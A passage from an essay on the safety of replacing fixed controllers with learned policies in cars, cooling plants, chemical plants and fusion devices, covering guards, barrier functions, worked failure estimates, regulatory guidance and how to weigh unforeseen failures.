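Now suppose the range sensor reads 10 percent too high. When it shows 43.3 metres, the true distance is 39.4. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes respond, which leaves 29.4 metres for braking, and the speed at impact is

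√(20² − 2 × 6 × 29.4) ≈ 6.9 metres per second.

That is about 25 km/h. Other small errors have similar effects.

| Error | True distance when the guard acts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 m | 0 |
| Range over-read by 10% | 39.4 m | 6.9 m/s |
| Brakes respond after 0.8 seconds | 43.3 m | 8.5 m/s |
| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 43.3 m | 11.5 m/s |

In each of these cases the guard's program runs exactly as written, and a proof of its logic would find nothing wrong.

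The designers can add a margin. To allow for both a wet road and a 10 percent over-reading, the guard must act when the sensor shows 66 metres, 50 percent farther than before. But this margin can make the guard brake unnecessarily. A driver who brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and stops two metres behind a queue of cars would never trigger the original guard. On a dry road with an accurate sensor, the cautious guard would brake hard during the same approach, about 34 metres from the queue.

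Miller and colleagues also object that recoverable sets can rule out safe uses of the untrusted controller. They instead train the switch by reinforcement learning, with a reward that penalises unsafe states. In most of their simulated scenarios, this let the untrusted controller run significantly more of the time. However, their safety proof applies to the best possible switch for a model of the plant, so a team still has to check that the trained switch is safe. The team would also be adding a learned component to the part of the system that was meant to be simple.

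### Filters, shields and output limits

A *filter* adjusts the learned command instead of handing control to another controller. For the car, ignoring the brake delay, define the margin as the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance:

h = d − v²/12.

The filter lets this margin shrink each second by no more than its current size. A little calculus turns that rule into a limit on the acceleration *a*:

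a ≤ 6 · (h/v − 1).

At 20 metres per second the limits are:

- at 60 metres, the policy may accelerate by up to 2 metres per second squared;
- at 53.3 metres, it may not accelerate at all;
- at 43.3 metres, it must brake at 3 or more;
- at 33.3 metres, it must brake at the full 6.

The filter therefore intervenes gradually and leaves the learned command unchanged when it is within the limit. Engineers call a function like *h* a *control barrier function*. Finding one is easy for a car on a straight road, but Miller and colleagues note that it can be hard when engineers don't know the unsafe states in advance.

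A *shield* removes unsafe options before the policy chooses. For every state, engineers work out which actions leave at least one strategy that can still keep the machine safe. This takes a model of the plant and can require a lot of computation. If the policy was trained with the shield, the shield usually has to remain after training, because the policy may never have learned to avoid the actions the shield removed.

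An *output limit* caps the command. It needs no model and no information about the surroundings, but it protects only against commands that are extreme in themselves. For example, a limit on the steering angle cannot stop a car from turning gently into a cyclist.

### What a guard depends on

The braking example shows that a guard needs reliable sensing. If the guard and the learned policy use the same camera, a single fault can disable both. Using different types of sensor reduces that risk but does not remove it, because heavy rain, for example, can degrade both a camera and a laser scanner.

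A guard also needs a correct model of the machine. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer surround a learner with two monitors derived from a computer-checked proof. One allows only actions that the proof covers. The other compares the machine's motion with the model's prediction. In the car, this second monitor would detect that the brakes were slowing the vehicle by 4 metres per second squared instead of 6. The warning is valuable if gentle braking triggers it a minute before an emergency, but nearly useless during the emergency itself. Once the model has proved wrong, the proof no longer identifies any safe action. Fulton and Platzer then allow the learner to try unverified actions and reward it for returning to conditions that the model describes.

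Engineers can also learn the model from data and add a margin for its likely error. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the guarantees such methods offer and the assumptions behind them. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, can support a guarantee that the machine will probably stay within its limits, but the engineer has to specify in advance how smooth the machine's behaviour is and what the measurement noise looks like. A simpler method fits a weighted sum of chosen formulas, and its error estimates are too small if those formulas do not suit the machine. A team that fitted a braking model to data from dry roads could therefore set too narrow a margin without any warning.

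The guard must also have a safe state or a safe controller to fall back on. For many machines this is a shutdown, but *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (Shahna and Mattila, 2025) adds a step before it, tested with a neural controller on a wheeled robot weighing about six tonnes. If the wheels stray too far from the commanded speed, a first safety layer switches to a less precise but more robust adaptive controller for the rest of the session. A second layer shuts the robot down if the tracking error grows too large even under that controller. Because both layers measure tracking error, neither would intervene if the robot accurately followed a command to drive into a wall.

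A fixed guard protects only against hazards that someone has listed in advance. The braking guard, for example, responds to obstacles straight ahead but not to deep water or a police officer's hand signal.

### False activations and dangerous stops

A guard can cause accidents if it acts on a false reading, as MCAS did. Suppose, using invented figures, that the car needs the braking guard once every million kilometres, and that the guard then prevents the crash nine times out of ten. Over the same distance, the sensor detects 100 obstacles that aren't there, and the guard brakes hard for each. If one in 100 of these stops leads to a collision from behind, the guard prevents an average of 0.9 crashes and causes 1. The crashes it causes may be milder, but the designers would have to show that.

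Waiting for confirmation reduces false activations but delays the necessary ones. Uber's test car suppressed hard braking for one second to reduce false activations. If the guard in the worked example waited an extra second, the car would hit the obstacle at 15.5 metres per second.

Stopping can also be the wrong response, as it was for the Teslas that stood in live freeway lanes. A data centre has a similar problem, because its servers keep producing heat after the cooling stops. So its guard has to hand over to another working controller, which someone must maintain and test for years even though it is hardly ever used.

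### Cooling data centres and buildings

Google began in 2016 with a system that only recommended settings for cooling its data centres. Operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out and asked whether the system could apply them itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the automatic system that Google then built with its sister company DeepMind. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud take in readings from thousands of sensors and predict how possible settings will affect energy use. The system then selects the most efficient settings that meet its safety constraints.

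Google kept the data centre's old control rules in place. The local control system checks the learned system's settings against its own constraints before implementing them. If the learned system violates a constraint or an operator switches it off, control passes smoothly to the on-site rules. Google also restricted the learned system to a narrow range of operation, accepting smaller savings as a result. Cooling efficiency was 12 percent better than the historical level at launch and about 30 percent better after nine months. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured, which would save more energy but reduce the protection that the narrow range provides.

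*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might be a form of predictive control. Learned predictions determine the settings in either case, so the label matters little here.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) published much more detail about a later trial in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with the building-management company Trane on the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned system and Trane's rules controlled the plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded data from the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned system used about 9 percent less energy on the campus and 13 percent less in the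 mixed-use building.

The learned system worked inside several fixed layers. It set targets such as water temperature, and conventional controllers on the equipment carried them out. The building's own software checked each action and could change it. The learned system also had to obey 59 constraints on its actions, which it could never break, and 24 on the resulting temperatures, flows and other readings.

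The 24 constraints show how a safeguard can depend on the component it checks. The system considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings at a time, and a group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the constrained readings for each one. The system discarded any combination for which a predicted reading, plus an allowance for disagreement between the networks, exceeded the limit. With a limit of 10 degrees, for example, it would discard a combination with a prediction of 9.2 and an allowance of 1. But all the networks learned from the same data, so they can all make the same wrong prediction, and that error then affects both the choice of settings and the check on it. The fixed checks in the building's software do not have this weakness.

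Writing the constraints was difficult. A facility manager could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but found it very hard to list every unacceptable situation in advance, which nobody had needed to do before. Some constraints conflicted, at times leaving no permitted action. Others were so tight that Trane's own rules broke them. The researchers found such errors partly by looking for actions that the old rules took but the learned system was forbidden to take, and Trane then helped to relax the constraints.

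Some sensor readings were also missing, stuck or physically implausible, and temperature sensors drifted over months. The learned system partly compensated for the drift, but when technicians recalibrated a sensor, its readings jumped, and a policy that had learned to correct the old error could keep correcting it until the next retraining. Daily retraining also meant that no version of the software built up a long test record.

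The team also took the choice of how many chillers to run away from the networks and used hand-written rules for it, leaving the other settings to the networks. Chillers should not switch on and off more than once in two hours, so choosing how many to run meant predicting demand much further ahead than the other settings required.

### A distillation column and a gas plant

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. At a chemical plant in Japan, then owned by JSR, one column had to separate two substances with similar boiling points while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could disrupt the process, and conventional control could not manage it, so experienced operators set the valves by hand. According to Yokogawa (2022), the maker of the control system, a policy trained by reinforcement learning ran the column for 35 days straight in January and February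 2022, and people only had to monitor it.

The companies trained the policy in a simulator built from the plant's design data and compared its decisions with past operating records, including records from times when problems occurred. They then fed it live data and asked veteran operators whether they agreed with its instructions. The policy began controlling the valves only after these checks. The plant's interlocks, which block an operation unless set conditions hold, and its emergency shutdown system remained in place. The companies also planned how staff would respond if the policy malfunctioned.

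The plant formally adopted the policy in 2023, after almost a year of use. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the policy used 40 percent less steam than manual control, worked through outside temperature changes of about 40 degrees and needed no replacement after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. In 2025 Yokogawa installed several learned controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they run the unit that removes acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) reports early results of 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5 percent less electricity. Engineers again connected the controllers to the existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply.

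These figures come from the seller, and the 40 percent is relative to manual operation, not a fixed controller. The operating record is also weak evidence about rare failures. By the 3/T formula, 35 days without a failure shows only that failures occur less than once every 12 days, and a full year shows less than once every four months. Yokogawa did not report in its announcements how often the interlocks had to act. If they never did, the policy has behaved well, but most of the evidence that the column is safe still comes from the interlocks.

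### Plasma in fusion machines

Fusion researchers have given learned policies more of the control task. Engineers usually build separate control loops for the plasma's current, shape and position, as *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) describes. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues instead trained a policy that read the magnetic sensors and drove all 19 control coils on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. It held a wide variety of plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

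In this case the policy replaced the fixed control laws, among other things. No operator could serve as a backup, because instabilities can grow within milliseconds, according to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025). The controller in that study, for an American tokamak, uses raw magnetic signals and skips the usual step of computing the plasma's shape, which takes one or two milliseconds, but a guard that limits the shape would still have to compute it.

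Some fixed limits remain around such policies. On China's HL-3 tokamak, *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) clips any command that would change a coil's voltage by more than 20 volts in a millisecond. This prevents sudden jumps, but permitted steps could still move the voltage by 200 volts in 10 milliseconds. The researchers enforce another hardware restriction, that the current in each coil may cross zero only once, with a penalty during training. Unlike the clip, the penalty discourages violations without making them impossible.

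Shutting down a plasma is also a control problem, because losing control of it can damage the machine. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used a learned model of the plasma to plan the shutdown, so learning is now used even in the fallback. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied learning to preventing the tearing instability in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) applies it to the plasma's magnetic configuration.

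| Installation | What the learned policy took over | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Choosing the cooling settings | Local constraints; the old rules as a fallback |
| Two buildings with Trane | Choosing most of the set points | Equipment controllers, safety checks, the old rules, the choice of how many chillers run |
| Japanese distillation column | Operators' manual valve settings | Interlocks and emergency shutdown |
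| Fadhili gas plant | Control of acid gas removal | The plant's existing safety functions |
| TCV tokamak | The control laws for current, shape and position | The control system in which the policy ran |
| HL-3 tokamak | Magnetic control | The limit on voltage changes |

The cooling and chemical projects kept their protective layers. Their savings support adding a learned policy inside fixed limits, but do not show what would happen if the limits were learned too. The fusion experiments went further, but the main risk was damage to a research machine.

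### Official guidance for industrial plants

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives operators of critical infrastructure voluntary advice on using AI in the computers that control physical equipment such as dams, water treatment works and traffic signals. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, co-wrote the document, which nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published in December 2025.

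The agencies' guidance largely matches what the cooling and chemical projects did. It says owners should first ask whether an established technology would meet their needs. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should set thresholds at which it does. The agencies say that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also say that adding AI to an existing control network "inevitably generates new failure states", which operators should add to their safety procedures. Operators can do this only if somebody can identify those states. If nobody can, the procedures can at least specify how to bypass the AI, which the agencies also request.

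Two recommendations are harder to follow. The agencies want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. But at Google, operators asked for the AI to control equipment directly because approving each step was too much work, and in a tokamak no person could react in time. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI lose the manual skills they need when it fails. At the Japanese plant, the policy replaced manual control, which is now the fallback and will become less reliable unless operators keep practising it.

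The guidance also suggests that software safety thresholds can move from fixed values to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. An anomaly detector may catch faults that a fixed threshold would miss. But it usually learns from data what is normal, so if it replaces the threshold instead of supplementing it, the plant loses a safeguard whose behaviour anyone can describe in a sentence.

### Does a guard remove the predictability cost?

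The case for guards is strong because the predictability cost arises only when safeguards stop a larger share of listed failures than of unlisted ones. If every safeguard worked like the tank's high-level switch, they would stop equal shares of both, and the cost would be zero however many failures were unlisted.

Guards also make testing feasible. Suppose a plant is allowed at most one accident per 1,000 plant-years. Showing that an unguarded policy meets this limit takes 3,000 plant-years of testing. If an independent guard fails one time in 100 when needed, the policy can rely on it as often as once every ten years and still meet the limit. Showing that takes 30 plant-years, or one year at 30 identical plants. On this view, a team with a good guard and a modest test record doesn't need to understand the policy at all.

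But the guard covers only the hazards its designers chose and can measure. Suppose 5 percent of the policy's dangerous failures lead to a hazard it does not cover. Out of 100 dangerous failures, 5 get through for that reason and about 1 because the guard fails on demand. With about 6 getting through instead of 1, the required test grows from 30 plant-years to about 180. Making the guard ten times as reliable would lower the total only from 6 to just over 5, because most of the remaining risk comes from gaps in the list of hazards. Sensing errors add to that risk in the same way.

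Moving the problem still helps the team, because it only has to list the harmful things the machine could do. The two buildings needed 83 constraints and long discussions with people who knew the plant, but the work succeeded. In city traffic, the guard would itself have to recognise people. The premise about safeguards therefore largely holds for open roads but fails for many closed industrial processes.

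Even in a closed plant, a guard protects less well if the policy relies on it too often. The protective device described earlier has 2 hidden failures per million hours and is tested yearly. If the old controller needed it once in ten years, the device would fail to respond about once in 1,100 years. If a learned policy needs it every week, almost every hidden failure causes an accident before the next test can reveal it, so the plant has an accident about once in 57 years. Operators should therefore record each time the guard intervenes and investigate a rising rate, even when no harm has occurred.

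## Whether an unforeseen failure should count for more than a known one

Suppose a fixed system kills 15 people a year through causes that engineers have listed, and a learned replacement would kill 10 through causes that nobody has listed. A regulator who counts each unlisted death double scores the replacement at 20 and keeps the fixed system. Five more people then die each year than if the regulator had switched, and listing the causes does not make those deaths any less bad for the victims' families. On this view, only *expected harm* matters, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of 100 deaths therefore counts the same as one certain death, and an unlisted failure should not count for more than a listed one of equal expected harm.

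Delay also harms people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves modelled American road deaths if self-driving cars were allowed on sale once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and if they were held back until they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the model's 500 scenarios.

| | Early release | Late release |
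|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, and in most of them over the near term too. These were projections, and no company sold such a car in 2020. The model also assumed that cars improve faster when many people use them. A company that improves its cars in its own limited fleet, as Waymo did, follows a third course that neither policy describes. And the early policy needs someone to establish that a car is 10 percent safer, which RAND acknowledged nobody had an accepted method for doing. (Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving company, though RAND says he had no influence on the work.)

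The argument now relies less on projections. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, writes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) that about 115 Americans die in crashes on an average day, and that a double standard for machines lets people die by slowing the adoption of safer cars. Waymo's crash figures suggest that suspending its service for a year, at four million miles a week, would mean about 42 more serious crashes if benchmark human drivers drove those miles instead.

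Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) criticizes presenting the debate over autonomous vehicles as a choice between one person on a railway track and five on another. The comparison does oversimplify, since the trolley problem has only two tracks and the number of people on each is certain, while a regulator has to estimate the deaths and can also allow a small fleet, or a large one restricted to easy roads. But this objection is about the estimates and the options, so it gives no reason to count a death from an unforeseen failure as worse than a death from a known one.

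Giving unforeseen failures extra weight is justified if the weight accounts for something that the estimate of expected harm leaves out. If the estimate already includes it, the extra weight counts it twice.

### Safeguards prepared in advance

Safeguards stop a smaller share of unlisted failures than of listed ones, but an estimate that applies the safeguards to each kind separately already accounts for this. Suppose an improved learned controller has 0.45 dangerous failures per 1,000 plant-years, a third of them unlisted. With the safeguards from the earlier worked example, 0.03 listed and 0.12 unlisted failures get through, for a total of 0.15, a quarter less than the fixed controller's 0.20. A manager who then doubles the unlisted figure because safeguards tend to miss such failures counts the same weakness twice, gets a total of 0.27, and rejects the safer controller.

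If the manager had only the raw failure counts, they would need to give unlisted failures more weight than listed ones. Doubling the weight would be much too little, because with these safeguards an unlisted failure is eight times as likely as a listed one to get through.

### Operators and drivers who must step in

The safeguard that estimates most often get wrong is a person. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and aircraft, explained why an operator who takes over from an automatic controller is worse at the job than one who was in control all along:

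- Nobody can watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour and stay effective.
- Manual skill fades without use, so a once expert operator may set the process swinging.
- An operator needs time to learn what the plant is doing. People taking over a manual shift used to come in 15 to 30 minutes early for this purpose.
- A good controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late, as the X-15's adaptive controller sometimes did.

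Some of these problems affect known failures too. Surprise matters for training because instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody knows about, so they can teach only general strategies, such as how to reason about a plant behaving strangely. Bainbridge also points out that operators get practice from frequent alarms, so the most successful automatic systems, where alarms are rare, may need the greatest spending on training.

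Drivers get much less training than plant operators. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) investigates two crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024. In each, a Ford steering itself at more than 70 miles per hour ran into a stationary car at night, and neither the driver nor the software braked. The San Antonio driver spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the central screen. He glanced at the road three times, for 0.4 seconds at most, and each glance reset the timer that would have warned him. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, probably using a phone, and travelling 27 miles per hour over the limit.

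The NTSB names overreliance on the automation in both probable causes. Ford also designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 miles per hour, so that it wouldn't brake suddenly for signs and bridges that its sensors can mistake for stopped cars. Ford left this behavior out of the manual, as Boeing left out something it knew about the 737 MAX.

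Two crashes cannot show how common the problem is, since distracted and drunk drivers also hit stationary cars without automation. Broader evidence is mixed. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, which covers month-long studies by IIHS, an American insurers' research group, links the technology to more distraction. IIHS (2024) compared crash records for BMW and Nissan models and found little sign that partial automation prevents crashes. That finding doesn't show that the technology causes harm, and the cars had older systems than the ones now on sale.

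Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* relays a warning from The New York Times that better software could even make the combination of car and driver more dangerous. As a hypothetical example, suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an alert driver misses one mistake in 100. The car then crashes once every 100,000 miles. An improved version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but its driver has come to trust it and misses one in five, so the car crashes once every 50,000 miles. The improved version is safer only if the driver misses fewer than one mistake in ten.

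The result also depends on who is driving. Tesla has advertised its system with a 93-year-old driver, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, notes that the people who need it most may be least able to supervise it. But Carscoops mentions a 72-year-old owner who sees poorly at night and credits her Tesla with saving a pedestrian. If she would otherwise drive at night without help, even a badly supervised system might reduce the harm.

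The estimate of harm should therefore include the effect of complacency. An analyst who uses the operator's record from before the replacement will underestimate the harm, and should correct the estimate instead of giving the failure extra weight. Experiments can also lead to underestimates. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 people in a driving simulator whose automation silently steered towards a motorcyclist in every automated trial. The researchers had warned them that it might fail. The study was meant to measure how much control drivers felt they had, and it would be a poor guide to how someone reacts after six months without a fault.

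### Identical copies failing together

Copies of one learned policy share its errors, so the average number of failures may not show whether they happen separately or together. For example, two systems might each have 1,000 sites. In the first, each site fails independently, with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year. In the second, the only danger is a shared fault that has a 0.5 percent chance of occurring each year and makes 100 sites fail when it does.

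| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of 10 or more in a year | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 200 |
| Chance of 100 at once in a given year | Practically zero | 1 in 200 |

The first system's expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001, or 1 a year, and the second's is 0.005 × 100, or 0.5 a year. By this measure alone, the second system, which has the shared fault, is twice as good. In any given year, it has a 99.5 percent chance of no failures. Over 30 years, though, there is a 14 percent chance that 100 sites fail together at least once.

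Whether this should change the decision depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. Suppose repair crews can reach 10 sites at once. A failure they reach does 1 unit of harm and one they can't reach does 5. The independent system still does about 1 unit of harm a year, because the crews can nearly always reach every failure. The shared fault does 10 + 90 × 5 = 460 units when it occurs, or 2.3 a year on average. The ranking reverses once a failure the crews can't reach does just over twice the harm of one they can.

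A mild version of this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a fire at a power substation put out traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, but some of them asked remote staff for confirmation, and according to Slotkin the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer. Cars stood still with their hazard lights flashing, several at the same intersections. There were no crashes or injuries, and the cars got through more than 7,000 dark intersections. But a remote team large enough for ordinary days was too small when many cars needed help for the same reason, whereas human drivers did not depend on a shared team to get through the dark signals.

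Shared faults also weaken the evidence from a large fleet. If 1,000 sites run for five years without a failure, the 3/T formula gives an upper limit of 0.6 independent failures a year across all the sites. But if a date or a regional blackout would trigger the fault everywhere at once, the sites together provide only five years of evidence instead of 5,000. The limit is then 0.6 such events a year, however many sites are added, which means 60 failures a year if each event affects 100 sites.

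An estimate of expected harm can include all of this if the analyst calculates the harm of 100 simultaneous failures directly instead of multiplying the harm of one by 100. Even when the totals are equal, someone may reasonably prefer the system with independent failures, because a disaster can break a community in a way that scattered accidents do not. That preference is about the size of an accident, not whether anyone foresaw it, so a known fault that strikes 100 sites, such as the same wrong calibration everywhere, deserves the same extra weight. Foreseeing a fault still matters indirectly, because owners who know that their sites share one can put different equipment at some of them.

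### Harm moved to other people

Expected harm is a total, so it does not show who is harmed. Suppose a replacement cuts deaths among vehicle occupants from 10 a year to 4 and raises deaths among pedestrians from 1 to 3. The total falls from 11 to 7, but the risk triples for pedestrians, who, unlike the occupants, neither chose the vehicle nor benefit from it.

In the two Ford crashes, the drivers who had switched on the automation had minor injuries, while the drivers of three stationary cars died. Those who died had never agreed to rely on another driver's attention to a partly automated car. But they were in danger from ordinary drivers too, and the NTSB found that the stationary driver in San Antonio was also impaired by alcohol. The crashes show that a failure of automation can harm people who didn't choose to use it, but they don't establish that automation shifted risk onto those people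 overall.

A better estimate of total deaths cannot answer this objection, because the objection depends on who dies, and a total leaves that out. The objection supports giving extra weight to harm that is shifted onto other people, which in the example means the two additional pedestrian deaths. Each of those deaths would have to count three times as much as an occupant's death to cancel out the six occupants saved. A regulator can decide whether that weight is reasonable, or require the maker to protect pedestrians better before approving the vehicle.

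The extra weight doesn't apply to every learned policy. Going by Waymo's record, for example, pedestrians gain as well. It can also apply to known failures, since a maker can knowingly move risk onto bystanders. But the injustice is harder to correct when the failure is unforeseen. People who know that a machine endangers them can keep away from it, demand a barrier or insure themselves, whereas nobody can tell in advance whom to warn or compensate for a failure mode that is still unknown.

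### Blame and learning after an accident

Slotkin describes research in which people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human who makes the same error, and suggests that forgiveness needs someone who could have acted otherwise. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, also notes that we treat deaths caused by a computer driver differently from those caused by a human one, and expects this to change.

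The wish for a culprit is understandable, but it is a weak reason to accept more deaths. The backlash it can lead to does matter, however. Kalra warned in 2017 that a backlash over one crash, even by a relatively safe self-driving car, could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life in the long run. She therefore thought the cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. A backlash belongs in the estimate as the chance that a crash ends the programme, multiplied by the lives the programme would have saved. Adding a further penalty because the public is afraid would count the fear twice.

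Blame also works badly when responsibility is divided. In a car with partial automation, the driver stays legally responsible, but George and colleagues cite evidence that people feel less responsible as automation takes over more of the task. If the manufacturer can blame the driver and the driver can blame the software, neither has much reason to prevent the next accident, which raises expected harm whether or not the failure was known in advance.

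An unforeseen failure can do less harm over time than a known one if people fix it once it appears. Suppose an unforeseen fault kills one person, and engineers then remove it from every copy. A known fault that everyone tolerates, and that kills one person every ten years, kills two in 20 years. Something similar happened with early airbags, which inflated with enough force to kill some children and small adults even in minor crashes. Regulators then let carmakers reduce the force, and most new cars had gentler airbags by 1998.

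This benefit depends on engineers finding the cause and on companies disclosing it. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a woman into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her. It did not detect her underneath and pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators, which kept them from learning about the one part of the crash that nobody had foreseen. According to Slotkin, Cruise later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine, but California had already suspended its permits, and General Motors eventually closed the company.

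Some evidence from medicine suggests that disclosing errors need not be ruinous. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation, and a 2010 study found that new claims and lawsuits fell. The result comes from one hospital system and may not apply to the car industry, but it weakens the excuse that disclosure costs too much.

An analyst should therefore estimate how quickly each kind of failure would be understood and repaired. Retraining a learned policy may not remove the error, in which case the estimate should include repeat failures. An unforeseen failure that is repaired everywhere within a week may deserve less weight than a known one that nobody intends to fix.

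### Known odds and unknown odds

Everything so far assumes that someone can put a probability on the failures. Economists speak of *risk* when the odds are known and *ambiguity* when they are not. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference in 1961 with two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. If drawing a red ball wins a prize, most people choose the first urn. Most people still choose it if the prize is for a black ball instead.

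No single estimate of the second urn's contents can explain both choices. Preferring the first urn when red wins suggests you think fewer than half the balls in the second are red, and preferring it when black wins suggests you think fewer than half are black. These can't both be true, since every ball is red or black. People who choose this way show *ambiguity aversion*, which means they avoid the second urn because its odds are unknown.

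Aversion to ambiguity can also affect whether a controller is replaced. Suppose a fixed controller has 2 harmful failures per 1,000 plant-years. A learned one has either 1 or 2.5, and nobody knows how likely each is. Someone who assumes even odds and looks only at expected harm would install the learned one, because its expected rate is 1.75. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule for people who are averse to ambiguity, which is to judge each option by its worst expected result across all the probabilities that the evidence allows. If the evidence rules out no probabilities, the learned controller's worst expected rate is 2.5, so the rule favors keeping the fixed one.

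Economists and philosophers still disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is rational. Leonard Savage argued that a rational person's choices must fit one set of probabilities, and Ellsberg's subjects broke that rule. Howard Raiffa objected in 1961 that anyone facing the second urn can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. The chance of winning is then one half, whatever the urn contains, so there is no need to avoid it. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that ambiguity aversion can lead people to abandon their own plans or turn down free information.

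Ellsberg considered the choices reasonable, and some people keep to them after hearing the objection. Defenders add that giving a precise probability without evidence is a pretence. Raiffa's coin doesn't help a plant owner much, because it relies on the gambler being able to bet on either colour, and nobody can arrange to benefit if the controller turns out to be bad. But with enough imagination, people can think of a terrible worst case for any new machine, so judging by the worst case would lead them to reject every replacement, including those that would save many lives.

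Some caution is justified even without ambiguity aversion. Suppose a harmless trial could show whether the learned controller's failure rate is 1 or 2.5 per 1,000 plant-years. The owner would install it if the rate were 1 and otherwise keep the fixed controller, whose rate is 2. If the two results are equally likely, the expected rate is 1.5, compared with 1.75 if the owner installs the learned controller at once. Trying it before committing therefore reduces expected harm, which matters especially when a replacement is hard to reverse. But telling the two rates apart would take thousands of plant-years, so for rare failures the ambiguity remains.

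In those cases, it is defensible to give moderately more weight to failures whose odds are unknown, if the same rule applies to both the fixed mechanism and the learned one. A relay with decades of service has fairly well-known odds of failure, so the rule rightly favors keeping it. A large hand-written program may not deserve that advantage, because its odds of failure can be unknown even though it is already installed.

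The fifth premise thus holds when harm shifts to people who did not bear it before, although surprise does not justify the extra weight in that case. It is more debatable when nobody can estimate the odds. An analyst who adds weight in either case should list it separately from the expected harm, with its size and the reason for it, so that people who reject the reason can remove it.

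## What safety cases and change rules ask of a replacement

Regulators had to decide how to treat new kinds of failure when software began replacing wiring, long before anyone proposed using neural networks instead. Under American nuclear rules, a change that could create a new type of accident needs approval in advance, even if it makes every known accident rarer. European railways have relied more on comparing the total risk before and after a change. Newer standards for learned components require a safety case, and European law now sets separate conditions for some machines and vehicles that use them.

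### Replacing analogue equipment in nuclear plants

The owner of an American nuclear plant may change its equipment without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change passes a test known as 10 CFR 50.59. The test dates from 1962, according to the Federal Register (1999). The owner compares the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which lists the accidents and malfunctions that analysts have evaluated.

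The current eCFR text of *Changes, tests, and experiments* sets eight conditions under which the owner must apply for approval. Six of them concern accidents and malfunctions.

| Effect of the change | The owner must apply if |
|---|---|
| A known accident becomes more frequent, or a known malfunction more likely | the increase is more than minimal |
| A known accident or malfunction has worse consequences | the increase is more than minimal |
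| An accident of a different type from any evaluated | it is possible |
| A malfunction with a different result from any evaluated | it is possible |

Under the rule, an owner can make a change that slightly increases known failures without applying to the NRC, but not one that introduces a new kind of failure. An owner who halves a controller's failure rate still has to apply if the change introduces one failure with a new result. The NRC may approve the change, because the test only determines which changes it reviews.

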